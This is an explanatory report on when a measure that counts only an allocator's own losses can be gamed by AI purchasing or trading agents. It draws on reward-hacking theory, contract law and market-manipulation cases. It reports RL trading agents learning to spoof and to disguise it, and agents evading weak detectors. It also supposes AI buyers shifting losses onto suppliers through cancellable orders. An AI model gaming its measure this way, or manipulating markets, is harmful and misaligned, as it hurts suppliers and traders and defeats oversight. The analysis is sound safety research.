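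## When can a measure that counts only the allocator's ledger be gamed?

A measure can leave out something important and still be safe to use. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. If the owner rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot can never get more reward by leaving the house dirtier overall. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms, even though that leaves the house dirtier.

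A measure that counts only the allocator's ledger misses any losses that a reversal leaves with other people, but it can be gamed only if the allocator can choose an option that looks better in its own accounts and does more damage in total. The $10 million component order is such an option if the manufacturer could instead make the part itself.

### Buying the machine or ordering the part

Suppose the manufacturer could buy the $4 million machine and make the component in-house. If it dropped the product on day 80, it could move the machine to another production line, where it would be worth $2 million. The supplier could still get only $1 million for the same machine. Leaving aside staff and competitors for now, these are the losses if the manufacturer drops the product:

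| | Buy the machine | Place the cancellable order |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's loss | $2 million | $0 |
| Supplier's loss | $0 | $3 million |
| Total loss | $2 million | $3 million |
| Under a $1 million cap on the manufacturer's own unrecoverable spending | Not allowed without approval | Allowed |

If the purchasing system responds to the cap by placing the order, its recorded loss falls from $2 million to zero, but the total loss rises from $2 million to $3 million.

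More generally, let o be the allocator's own loss from an option and x the loss to everyone else. Replacing option A with option B games the measure if

0 < o(A) − o(B) < x(B) − x(A).

The allocator's loss falls, but other people's losses rise by more. In this case the two differences are $2 million and $3 million.

The cap does harm only if the manufacturer would otherwise have bought the machine, and a manufacturer that cares only about its own money might place the order even without a cap. Suppose making the part in-house saves $1.5 million if the product goes ahead, and there is a 20% chance that it will not. Buying the machine then gains the manufacturer $800,000 on average (80% of $1.5 million, minus 20% of $2 million), so it would buy the machine out of self-interest. With the cap, the system has to wait for approval or place the order. Placing the order raises the average unrecoverable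 loss from $400,000 to $600,000, and the manufacturer also gives up the saving. If the chance of dropping the product were above about 43%, the manufacturer would have placed the order anyway and the cap would change nothing.

### Random errors and errors with a direction

Ordinary bookkeeping mistakes are less of a problem. Suppose the ledger misstates each loss by up to $50,000 in either direction. A system that picks the lowest recorded loss among a hundred suppliers will tend to pick one whose loss is understated, so the actual loss will tend to be somewhat higher than the recorded one. But a mistake of that size cannot make a $3 million loss look like zero, and a lower recorded loss still usually means a lower actual one. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) separates the two problems in measures of employees' performance into risk, which is the noise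 in a measure, and distortion, which is the extent to which it rewards the wrong actions.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out when an error becomes harmful. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They treat a score as the true goal plus an error. If both follow a normal distribution, then among options with a very high score m, the average value of the goal is about

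m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them. If a is 4, b is 1 and the two are unrelated, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of the goal. The score exaggerates, but pursuing it still helps. The paper assumes that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption the same formula can turn negative. If b is 9 and c is −5, each extra point of score costs a third of a point of the goal.

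A ledger-only measure can err because choosing a cancellable contract lowers the recorded loss while increasing the part of the loss that the ledger omits. These errors are probably uneven, since most cancellations cost a supplier little but a few leave it with a useless machine. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that rare but very large errors make it more likely that pursuing a measure is useless or harmful. The results apply to scores that can rise without limit, whereas a recorded loss cannot go below zero. They indicate which errors to worry about but do not predict how a capped purchasing system would behave.

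### Rewarding one task of several

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts long before anyone applied it to AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) includes a model in which a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and helpful. The job is worthless without some care. The builder has a limited appetite for work but will do a moderate amount without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, every hour of care costs the builder money, so care falls to zero. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder does not mind risk.

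This result depends on the two tasks competing for the builder's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a teacher whose school can test basic skills but not higher-level thinking. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best reward for each unit of effort on basic skills is

B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of that effort, B₂ is the value of effort on higher-level thinking, and k is how much of the second kind each unit of the first displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and k is 0.5, the best reward is zero. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, so that k is −0.5, the best reward is 2, which is more than the basic skills are worth on their own.

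If the cancellation fee rises every week, a buyer with doubts saves money by cancelling early, which also reduces the supplier's loss. Rewarding a low recorded loss then helps both. But when the manufacturer orders the part instead of buying a machine, it saves $2 million by moving a larger loss to the supplier. A ledger-only measure may therefore improve decisions about when to cancel and worsen decisions about what kind of contract to sign. If cancellation is free for 90 days, the measure doesn't encourage early cancellation either, because cancelling on day 2 saves the buyer no more than cancelling on day 80.

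Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that quality has several dimensions, evaluators measure only some of them, the system has limited resources, and it responds to evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far evaluation, rather than the designer's actual goals, drives the system's behaviour. The system gives an unmeasured dimension only 1 − λ of the weight that the designer would. They prove that it then puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions, whatever training method produced it. Their proof assumes that work on one dimension never improves another, so it does not cover cases like the teacher whose two tasks support each other.

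If the purchasing system gives full weight to its own losses and a weight of 1 − λ to the supplier's, it prefers the order when 3 × (1 − λ) is less than 2, that is, when λ is above one third. It can therefore give the supplier's losses nearly two-thirds the weight of its own and still make the wasteful choice.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems get more tools, because evaluators have to check combinations as well as single tools. With 5 tools and their 10 pairs, there are 15 things to check, but with 50 tools there are 1,275. An evaluator that can run three checks per tool would cover everything in the first case and 12% in the second. If only one pair in ten mattered, the same number of checks would cover 87% of what 50 tools require, although coverage would still fall eventually as the number of tools grew.

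### How bad it can get, and on which menus

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that keeps optimising a goal that omits some of what people value. In the model, people always want more of every attribute of the world, but limited resources prevent anyone from raising all of them at once. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes.

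One example is a website's recommendation system scored on four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so a balanced system can reach 5 on each, for a total of 20. If variety and community well-being can fall to zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality reaches about 7.1 on each of those two, but the total drops to about 14.

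The damage depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome can become arbitrarily bad if these attributes have no effective floor and if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The supplier's machine has a floor, because it can lose at most $3 million in value. But a system that placed similar orders with 50 suppliers could cause $150 million in losses that don't appear on its own ledger. The model also assumes that the system gains something by running down what its goal omits. A purchasing system gains nothing from cancelling an order for parts it still needs, however much the cancellation would hurt the supplier.

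*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent with a poorly specified goal does great harm, while one with suitably limited abilities can still improve on the present situation. A purchasing system that can choose only among approved suppliers and standard contracts may therefore do well under a cap that would fail if the system could invent new kinds of contract.

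Skalse and colleagues study this dependence on the available choices. They call two measures hackable if some change in behaviour improves one and worsens the other. In symbols, there are two policies (rules for choosing actions), π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average scores on the two measures. If a system can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, any two measures are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. If the system has only a finite list of policies, there is always some imperfect measure that is safe to use. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the second result, which fails for certain lists, including any list of just two. With two options, a measure that prefers one of them either agrees with the goal or reverses it.

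Suppose a shopping agent has three options: do nothing, order shoes and return them free of charge, or buy the machine and then drop the product. The ledger scores returning the shoes the same as doing nothing, which is slightly wrong because the return costs the seller $10, but it never ranks a more harmful option above a less harmful one. If the cancellable component order is added, the ledger ranks a $3 million loss as better than a $2 million one.

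The measure can also be gamed, though only technically, if the agent is allowed to choose at random. A one-in-a-million chance of buying the machine costs $2 on average, and the whole $2 appears on the ledger. Ordering and returning the shoes therefore looks better on the ledger, even though it does $8 more damage. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and they suggest ignoring small reversals. They add that a hackable measure won't necessarily be hacked.

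*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. It starts with a measure that tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour, and counts the measure as hacked if optimising it leads to a worse result than that behaviour did. A purchasing system, for example, could be compared with the company's human buyers before the cap. If those buyers rarely used free cancellation, their recorded losses would have risen and fallen with their total losses, and the cap would look well founded. The two could stop moving together once the cap gave the system a reason to choose cancellable orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends validating a measure under the pressures it will face in use, while noting that not every imperfect measure becomes harmful.

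### When the supplier charges for cancelling

Suppliers know that buyers cancel, and they can charge for it. With a $3 million cancellation fee, the manufacturer's ledger shows the whole loss on the machine and the supplier breaks even. Both options now exceed the cap, so a person has to approve either one. A system that tries to keep its recorded losses low would favor buying the machine, which is also the less wasteful choice. If everyone could charge for what they lose, a ledger-only measure would count every loss. SoftBank's non-refundable advances worked much like a cancellation fee.

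A fee should also make cancellations rarer. *Pricing the Right to Renege in Search Markets* (2025) models trucking companies that can back out of shipments they have won at auction. In the model, a higher penalty makes a company less likely to cancel if the price and timing stay the same. This is a prediction, because penalties in the data varied too little to measure the effect directly.

The ledger ranks the two options correctly only if the fee is above $2 million. If the fee is $1 million or less, the order still stays within the cap. If it is between $1 million and $2 million, both options need approval, but the order still has the lower recorded loss.

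The supplier might raise its price instead of charging a fee. With a 20% chance of cancellation, its average loss on the machine is $600,000, so it would break even over many such orders by adding $750,000 to the price of each one that goes ahead. The manufacturer would still record no loss on a cancelled order. The higher price would give it a reason to make the part itself, but the cap would still block the machine and allow the order.

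Charging works less well for people who have no contract with the manufacturer. The workers can partly protect themselves by asking the supplier for higher wages or severance pay, which the supplier can add to its fee. The competitor that closed a $2 million production line has nobody to charge. With a $3 million fee, the ledger would include only $3 million of the $5 million total. If the machine were harder to redeploy, so that buying it would cost the manufacturer $3.5 million and leave the competitor unharmed, the order would look $0.5 million cheaper on the ledger but do $1.5 million more damage overall.

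Some suppliers cannot insist on a cancellation fee. A supplier that depends on one large customer may accept free cancellation to keep the account, and clothing brands in 2020 refused to pay even for fabric that factories had already bought. AI negotiators could add to this pressure. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the software companies Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage purchasing negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. An agent scored only on the buyer's ledger would improve its score by bargaining away the fee that makes the ledger accurate. This is an inference from the incentives, not an observed case.

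A supplier also has to know how likely a cancellation is. Suppose it earns $500,000 if the order goes ahead and loses $3 million if the buyer cancels. Free cancellation is then worth accepting if the chance of cancellation is below one in seven. A supplier that believes the chance is 10% expects to gain $150,000. If the buyer knows the chance is 20%, the supplier loses $200,000 on average. The supplier may correct its estimate if the same buyer keeps cancelling, but only after it has bought the machine. Armony and Plambeck (2005), in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, show how a manufacturer can misjudge demand and invest badly when customers place the same order with two distributors. This problem contributed to a $2.2 billion write-off at the network equipment maker Cisco.

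Finally, a fee is worth only what the buyer can pay. If the manufacturer orders through a subsidiary that has $500,000 in assets, a $3 million fee costs the subsidiary at most $500,000. The supplier loses the other $2.5 million, and the order stays within the cap. A deposit avoids this problem, but a supplier with little bargaining power may not get one.

### Conditions for gaming, and whether intent matters

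A ledger-only measure is gameable under these conditions:

- Other people spend or give up something because of an allocation and cannot recover it after a reversal.
- The allocator can choose an option that reduces its own loss but increases other people's losses by more, even after any fees it would have to pay.
- The score influences the choice, for example because it decides which purchases need approval or which system a company keeps using.
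- No separate rule or review blocks that option.

Removing any one of these conditions is enough to prevent gaming. A household shopping agent that returns shoes mostly fails the second condition, so the ledger is a reasonable measure for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising an incomplete goal is safe if the system leaves everything the goal omits unchanged, though they admit that this is hard to do without a full list of what is omitted. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often restrict what workers may do when they cannot measure the results. A company could similarly require approval for any large cancellable order that a supplier would need new equipment to fill.

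The measure can be gamed without any intent to deceive. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that the gap between a measure and its goal is a property of the measure, not of the optimiser's intentions. Wang and Huang require only that a system behave as if it were maximising a score. A company could even game its own measure by accident if it tried ten purchasing systems and kept the one with the fewest unrecoverable losses on its ledger. That system might be the one that most often used cancellable orders, although nobody had designed it to.

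*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect without any deception. Language models played the Beer Distribution Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer order stock from one another. Each model was told to minimise its own costs over 20 rounds, with 32 runs of each set-up. When one of the three upstream companies was given a model that reasoned better, that company's costs fell but the total for the whole chain rose. The effect disappeared when the models could see one another's stock and unfilled orders. The experiment is only an analogy, because the game had no cancellations and no score for reversibility. It is also not evidence that the models are selfish by nature, since they were following instructions.

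A system can count the supplier's losses in full and still fail to protect the supplier. If it wrongly predicts that the supplier will wait until the cancellation period ends before buying the machine, it will expect the order to do no harm. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies errors of this kind, where a system's model of the world ranks two policies in the wrong order. It finds these errors harder to rule out than errors in the goal, because even limiting the system to a short list of policies does not guarantee that a useful but imperfect model is safe.

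Intent affects how much damage to expect and who deserves blame. An allocator that drifts towards cancellable orders will cause large losses only where suppliers happen to react strongly, while one that is trying to harm a competitor can look for the orders that provoke the strongest reaction. But a company can check for gaming without determining what its system intended. If cancellable orders become much more common after the cap takes effect, and suppliers' losses rise with them, the measure has a problem.

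## Have cancellable orders been used to change what others do?

Some traders have gone to prison for tricking other people into trading by placing orders they planned to cancel. Industrial buyers also order more than they want and cancel the rest, but they usually do it to get goods sooner, and suppliers can retaliate. Companies sometimes announce factories and never build them, though there is little evidence that many do so to mislead competitors.

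A trader can also move prices with orders that go through, if later trades cancel out the earlier ones.

### Trades that cancel out but leave the price changed

A round trip is a series of trades that returns the trader's holding to where it began. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) call a round trip price manipulation if the trader can expect to profit from it. Part of a trade's effect on the price may be temporary and change only what the trader pays. The rest is permanent and affects everyone who trades later. If the permanent part depends only on the size of the order and does not vary with time, it must be linear to rule out price manipulation, so an order for 100 shares must permanently move the price 100 times as far as an order for one.

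Suppose that all impact is permanent, and leave out news and other people's trades. The price of the nth trade is then

pₙ = pₙ₋₁ + U(qₙ),

where qₙ is the number of shares bought (negative for a sale) and U is the price impact. The profit on a round trip is −Σ pₙqₙ, with the qₙ adding up to zero. Huberman and Stanzl prove that a trader who can trade often enough will find a profitable round trip unless U(q) = λq for some constant λ.

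For example, suppose a share costs $10 and each order moves the price by one cent times the square root of the number of shares in the order. A trader who buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by a cent each time, to $11. Selling all 100 in one block then lowers it by only 10 cents, to $10.90. With linear impact of one cent per share, the block sale would lower the price by $1, back to $10.

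| | Square-root impact | Linear impact |
|---|---|---|
| Price after buying | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Total paid for 100 shares | $1,050.50 | $1,050.50 |
| Price received per share | $10.90 | $10.00 |
| Total received | $1,090.00 | $1,000.00 |
| Trader's profit | $39.50 | −$50.50 |
| Final price compared with the start | 90 cents higher | Unchanged |

The trader ends with no shares in both cases, so a measure of reversibility based on holdings would treat both as fully reversed. But with square-root impact, the next buyer pays about 90 cents more than before. With linear impact, the price returns to $10, and the trader has lost $50.50 by moving it temporarily. Selling the shares one at a time would reduce that loss to $1, but no way of splitting the orders would produce a profit.

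If large orders move the price more than proportionally, the trader does the opposite, buying in blocks and selling in small lots. If purchases move the price more than sales of the same size, the trader can profit even by buying and selling in equal lots. Several empirical studies have estimated price impacts that are nonlinear or that differ between purchases and sales. Taken literally, these estimates mean that manipulation is possible, but Huberman and Stanzl suggest that the studies may have confused temporary with permanent effects, or missed changes over time.

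Even when price impact is linear, a trader may be able to profit from it if it changes over time. In one of their examples, each share bought raises the price by one unit in the first two periods, and trades in the third period don't affect the price. A trader who buys q shares in each of the first two periods and sells them all in the third can expect a profit of q².

In real markets, much of a trade's impact fades. Gatheral (2008), in *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, considers impact that grows with the speed of trading to the power δ and fades with time to the power −γ. Buying slowly and selling fast is then unprofitable only if

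γ + δ ≥ 1.

He cites estimates of about 0.4 for γ and 0.6 for δ, so real markets seem close to the limit. His calculation leaves out costs such as the gap between buying and selling prices, which make manipulation harder. When impact fades, the price recovers, but people who traded at the distorted price keep their gains and losses.

Other investors' rules can make a round trip profitable again. Some funds aim for a fixed level of volatility, so they hold fewer shares when prices have recently moved a lot. A fund with a 10% target might be fully invested when measured volatility is 10%, but have to cut its holding to 80% when volatility reaches 12.5%. A trader who makes the price jump and fall back raises measured volatility, and can then profit from the fund's forced sales. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) shows that this can work even in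 a market that passes Huberman and Stanzl's test.

They also cautiously estimate that, for a single asset, such funds can hold about a sixth of a day's average trading before the market becomes vulnerable. In their example of an exchange-traded fund with $600 billion in assets and $5 billion of daily trading, that limit is $825 million, or 0.14% of its assets. If the volatility-targeting funds held the equivalent of a full day's average trading, the market would fail the test in about two-thirds of the simulated conditions. Calm markets are the most vulnerable because even a small jump raises measured volatility by a large proportion.

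These figures come from a model, not from observed attacks. But the mechanism would also work on a supplier that buys a machine whenever a large order arrives, because anyone who knows that rule can place an order to trigger the purchase.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

A round trip puts the trader's money at risk because every order executes. Spoofing avoids most of that risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned it in US futures markets and defined it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

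Spoofing depends on the order book, the list of prices and quantities at which people offer to trade. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a spoofer places large orders on one side of the book to trigger trades on the other. For example, a spoofer who wants to sell at a good price places a small sell order and several large buy orders. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. Once the small order has gone through, the spoofer cancels the large ones.

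Firms that quote prices all day cancel most of their orders as the market moves, so cancelling is not suspicious in itself. These cancelled orders may still affect someone watching the order book in the same way as orders meant to deceive. The law therefore has to use intent to distinguish ordinary cancelling from deception, and prosecutors usually infer intent from patterns of trading.

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person convicted of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks in 2011. His software placed small orders that he wanted filled and large ones on the opposite side of the market. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia wanted it to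 act like a decoy. Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have traded with them while they were open. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

The large orders cost Coscia almost nothing directly, and his main risk was that someone would accept one before he cancelled it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had already made him and his firm give up the $1.4 million and pay a penalty of the same size. If those were the only sanctions, spoofing would be profitable on average for anyone with less than a 50% chance of getting caught. Prison and trading bans therefore probably provide much of the deterrence. Some exchanges also charge traders who cancel far more orders than they fill, but these charges make ordinary price-quoting more expensive too.

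Changing what other traders can see may work better than punishment. A 2013 study by Lee, Eom and Park used records from the Korean stock exchange, which at first published the total quantity of orders on each side of the market without showing the price of every order. Spoofers placed large orders so far from the current price that they were unlikely to go through, but the orders still increased the published total. The spoofers earned substantial extra profits. Spoofing fell sharply after the exchange stopped publishing the totals.

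Spoofing can hurt some traders and help others. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with 500 traders who placed random orders around their own valuations, 500 who traded when the price differed from their valuations, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing hurt the ten fast traders, and larger fake orders hurt them more, up to a limit. The other thousand traders did slightly better, presumably because the fast traders had been profiting at their expense. Adding up everyone's gains and losses could therefore understate the harm to the deceived traders.

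Individual profits also don't measure the harm spoofing does by making prices less informative. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which reviews several such simulations, concludes that spoofing makes markets less efficient and makes it harder for prices to reflect what assets are worth.

### Whether trading agents learn to do this

In simulated markets, some learning programs have learned to spoof without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* describes a trader, trained by reinforcement learning only to make a profit, that discovered spoofing as long as it could place and cancel orders. Another model learned both to spoof and to make its orders look like ordinary price-quoting. These results show that pursuing profit can be enough to produce spoofing, but only in markets where other traders respond to the order book in ways a spoofer can exploit.

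Not every such study is good evidence that a program can discover manipulation on its own. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that an earlier experiment gave its program ready-made manipulative moves and tested only when it would choose them. They instead tested whether a program could find profitable round trips in a market where large orders move the price less than in proportion to their size.

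Their agent's only inputs were the price, the time and its own holding. After 500 practice episodes of 21 trades each, it had learned to buy in the first 20 trades and sell everything in the last. In 1,000 new simulations, this strategy made a small, statistically significant profit when volatility was low or moderate, but no detectable profit when it was high. A conventional method that estimated how the market worked from the same number of examples lost money on average at all three volatility levels.

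However, the set-up made the strategy easier to find, because the reward for each step favoured buying and the rules required the agent to end with no shares. When Tsaknaki and colleagues changed the sign in the reward, the agent sold first and bought the shares back at the end. The experiment shows that a simple program can learn a profitable manipulation, but it is weaker evidence that the program would do so if rewarded only for trading profit.

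There is less evidence on language models, but it is more reassuring. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models legitimate tasks in a simulated market and recorded no alerts for placing and cancelling orders manipulatively. One of the models also refused to design a spoofing strategy. Legitimate tasks give a model little reason to spoof, so a model trained to maximise trading profit might behave differently.

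A ban based on intent is hard to apply to a program that found spoofing by trial and error, because its owner may not have intended it to spoof. The program also has no reputation or freedom to lose, but developers can penalise spoofing during its training. *Learning Not to Spoof* aimed to use a spoofing detector to discourage the behaviour in a trading program that would otherwise learn it. A program trained against a weak detector may learn to avoid detection rather than to stop spoofing.

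### Duplicate orders

Customers who expect a shortage often place the same order with several sellers and cancel the other orders when one seller delivers. They want the product sooner and have no particular wish to mislead the manufacturer, but it may be misled anyway because it receives more than one order for a single sale.

Armony and Plambeck model a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. Let λ be the rate at which customers arrive at each distributor, P the share of the time when both are out of stock, and α the chance that a customer who would have to wait orders from both. A manufacturer that does not know about the duplicates overestimates demand at each distributor by

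λ × α × P.

Suppose 100 customers a week arrive at each of two distributors, both distributors are out of stock 40% of the time, and half the customers who arrive at those times order from both. The manufacturer then sees 120 orders a week at each distributor. It also underestimates customers' patience, because it counts each cancelled duplicate as a customer who gave up waiting.

When capacity is expensive, the manufacturer may at first build too little of it, even though it overestimates demand. Customers who order twice take whichever unit arrives first, so the two distributors' supplies work like a single pool. When capacity is very scarce, an extra unit of it saves more sales than the manufacturer expects. In Armony and Plambeck's numerical examples, a manufacturer that repeatedly re-estimates demand and adjusts its capacity eventually has too much.

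According to MHL News' *Market Trends*, before Cisco's write-off, customers tired of waiting for its products began placing duplicate orders with several distributors. Cisco stockpiled components, added workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts. Customers then cancelled the duplicates, and the new orders Cisco had expected did not arrive. Armony and Plambeck argue that the economic downturn was not the only cause of the write-off, but their model does not show how much of the loss came from duplicate orders.

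A duplicate order costs the customer almost nothing if cancelling is free. The customer also risks little harm to their reputation, because the manufacturer deals with distributors and may not know who the final customers are. If it knew, it could match orders that the same customer placed at about the same time and count them once, which would correct the demand estimate without punishing anyone. A cancellation fee would discourage duplicates, but it would also fall on customers whose plans had changed.

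### Inflated forecasts and suppliers that remember

Buyers who deal with the same supplier for years have more to lose. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) followed more than 3,000 orders that one of the world's largest chip makers placed with 78 suppliers of its production machines over two years. The chip maker gave suppliers "soft orders" two years or more ahead. These were not legally binding, so it could change or cancel them. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted delivery.

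The machines took so long to build that a supplier that waited for the firm order would probably deliver late, while one that started early risked having a half-built machine that nobody else wanted. In one case, the chip maker forecast in September 1999 that it would need a machine, kept the same delivery date for months, and cancelled in May 2000. The suppliers knew that the chip maker had a reason to exaggerate its needs, which was to get them to set aside capacity.

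Suppliers were slower to deliver the chip maker's later orders if it had often cancelled orders with them or changed delivery dates. The chip maker retaliated in turn, giving more inflated forecasts to suppliers that had delivered late in the past. Terwiesch and colleagues compare this to tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating for as long as the other side does.

Suppliers may have held back because of the risk of cancellation. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from a supplier's decisions that it treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and so started work conservatively.

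The chip maker records no loss on the day it cancels a soft order. Its loss comes later, when another machine arrives late and leaves the rest of a production line idle. A ledger-only measure taken at the time of cancellation would therefore miss the cost to the allocator as well as the cost to the supplier. SoftBank, by contrast, lost money as soon as it changed its turbine plans.

The results do not establish that the chip maker inflated every forecast it later cut. Demand for chips rises and falls steeply, and an honest buyer would also cancel many machines in a slump. A supplier may not be able to tell these cancellations from ones caused by inflated forecasts, so it may punish both. Some machines may also have been harder to plan for and build, which would link cancellations to late deliveries without any retaliation.

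The setting was also unusual because neither side could easily leave. The chip maker bought each type of machine from a single supplier, and the suppliers depended on it for future business. Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, finds that honest forecasting is more likely when the industry is stable, firms value long relationships and exaggeration is easy to detect. An agent that buys from a new supplier each time would not meet this resistance unless suppliers shared information about the agent.

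### Plans that companies announce and drop

A company can try to influence competitors by announcing a new factory before it orders anything. If competitors believe the announcement, they may cancel their own plans, and the company can then drop the project at little cost. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, tested part of this idea on announced expansions in eleven North American industries.

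Companies were more likely to abandon a project if rivals unexpectedly announced projects of their own in the following year. Each additional announcement raised the estimated odds of abandonment by about 25%, or by over 60% when counting only projects in the same region. This effect appeared only in less concentrated markets. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, report that Christensen and Caves found the opposite where a few companies dominated, which suggests that companies there defended their plans.

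An announcement can therefore change what rivals build, but this does not show that anyone announced a project intending to drop it. Many of the abandoned projects were probably real plans that became unattractive as more competitors appeared. Projects announced without a date were far more likely to be abandoned, so a careful competitor could discount them.

Christensen and Caves found no clear evidence that reputation led companies to finish the projects they announced. They tried six measures of a company's record of finishing announced projects, and none was a statistically significant predictor of whether it would finish the next one. They had no records from before 1977, so they may have missed reputations that companies built earlier. Small companies announced a disproportionate number of projects and abandoned more of them, partly because they more often planned entirely new sites.

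From 1965 to 1995, a trade journal published US car makers' production plans up to six months ahead, and later their revisions. Doyle and Snyder found that when one company announced a large plan, its rivals tended to raise their own plans and output, so a bluff meant to make them cut production would have failed. General Motors and Ford responded to each other, as did Ford and Chrysler, but General Motors and Chrysler did not.

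The most likely explanation is that each company treated a rival's plan as information about how many cars people would buy. When a strike cut one company's production, its rivals produced more, since a strike is not evidence about demand. A manufacturer that exaggerated its plans to scare off competitors would have encouraged them to build more cars. If it then cut its own output, its competitors could have been left with unsold cars, though they could also revise their plans as the month approached.

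The companies show little sign of having exaggerated much, at least in their short-term plans. General Motors' plans for the month ahead averaged about 339,000 cars, and its output averaged 327,000. Strikes reduced its output by about 8,000 cars a month on average, roughly two-thirds of the gap. At Ford, strikes reduced output by slightly more than the whole gap.

These findings make it hard to predict how competitors would respond to the $10 million component order. If they took the order as a sign of strong demand, they might expand, as the car makers did. If they expected the manufacturer to fill the market, they might abandon their own plans, as some paper companies did.

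## Which effects on others should a reversal have to repair?

When a restaurant starts buying bread from a new bakery, the old bakery loses sales and may close, but few people would say the restaurant owes it anything. If a measure of reversibility counted every such effect, ordinary trade would look irreversible. Courts and economists have both had to decide which losses call for a remedy, and their answers differ.

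### What a broken promise costs

*The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) distinguishes three aims a court can have when someone breaks a contract. The court can make the party that broke it return what it received (the restitution interest), repay what the other side lost by acting on the promise (the reliance interest), or hand over the value of what it promised (the expectation interest).

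Suppose the manufacturer had no right to cancel the $10 million component order but backed out on day 80. The supplier has lost $3 million on the machine and spent $200,000 on hiring and training. It would have made a profit of $400,000 from the buyer it turned away, and $500,000 after all costs from the manufacturer's order.

| Interest | What the manufacturer would pay the supplier |
|---|---|
| Restitution | $0, because the supplier has not delivered anything |
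| Reliance, counting only money spent | $3.2 million |
| Reliance, including the order it refused | $3.6 million |
| Expectation | $3.7 million: the $500,000 profit plus the $3.2 million that the price would have covered |

Restitution is the closest legal counterpart to the allocator's own ledger. It requires only that each side give back what it got, so it is complete once the supplier returns the deposit. Reliance is the closest counterpart to the residual effect. Fuller and Perdue describe its aim as putting the supplier back where it was before the promise, but they also say that reliance can include opportunities the supplier gave up. Including those opportunities changes the baseline from where the supplier was before the promise to where it would have been without the order.

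Both of the larger sums shrink if the supplier can limit its losses, as courts expect it to do. If other customers would use the machine enough that the supplier loses only $1.5 million on it, the reliance figure and each figure below it fall by $1.5 million.

Fuller and Perdue think restitution has the strongest claim to a court's help. Following Aristotle, they argue that if one person takes a dollar from another, the gap between them grows by two dollars, but if the second person merely loses a dollar, it grows by one. They think expectation has the weakest claim, because protecting it gives the supplier something it never had. They call the loss of a promised profit "not a datum of nature but the reflection of a normative order", meaning that the $500,000 is a loss only if someone has already decided that the supplier was entitled to it.

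Courts nevertheless award expectation as the normal rule, and Fuller and Perdue offer practical reasons. People find it hard to prove everything they did and gave up because of a promise, so the promised value can be the best available estimate of their loss. A doctor who charges the full fee for a missed appointment is charging for the patient who could have had that slot. If markets were perfect, the order a business turned down would have been as profitable as the one it accepted, and reliance and expectation would be equal. Businesses would also hesitate to act on agreements if they could recover only the losses they could prove. Later scholars have questioned how well the three interests explain what courts do, but the interests remain a convenient way to see how much the choice of effects to repair depends on the remedy's aim.

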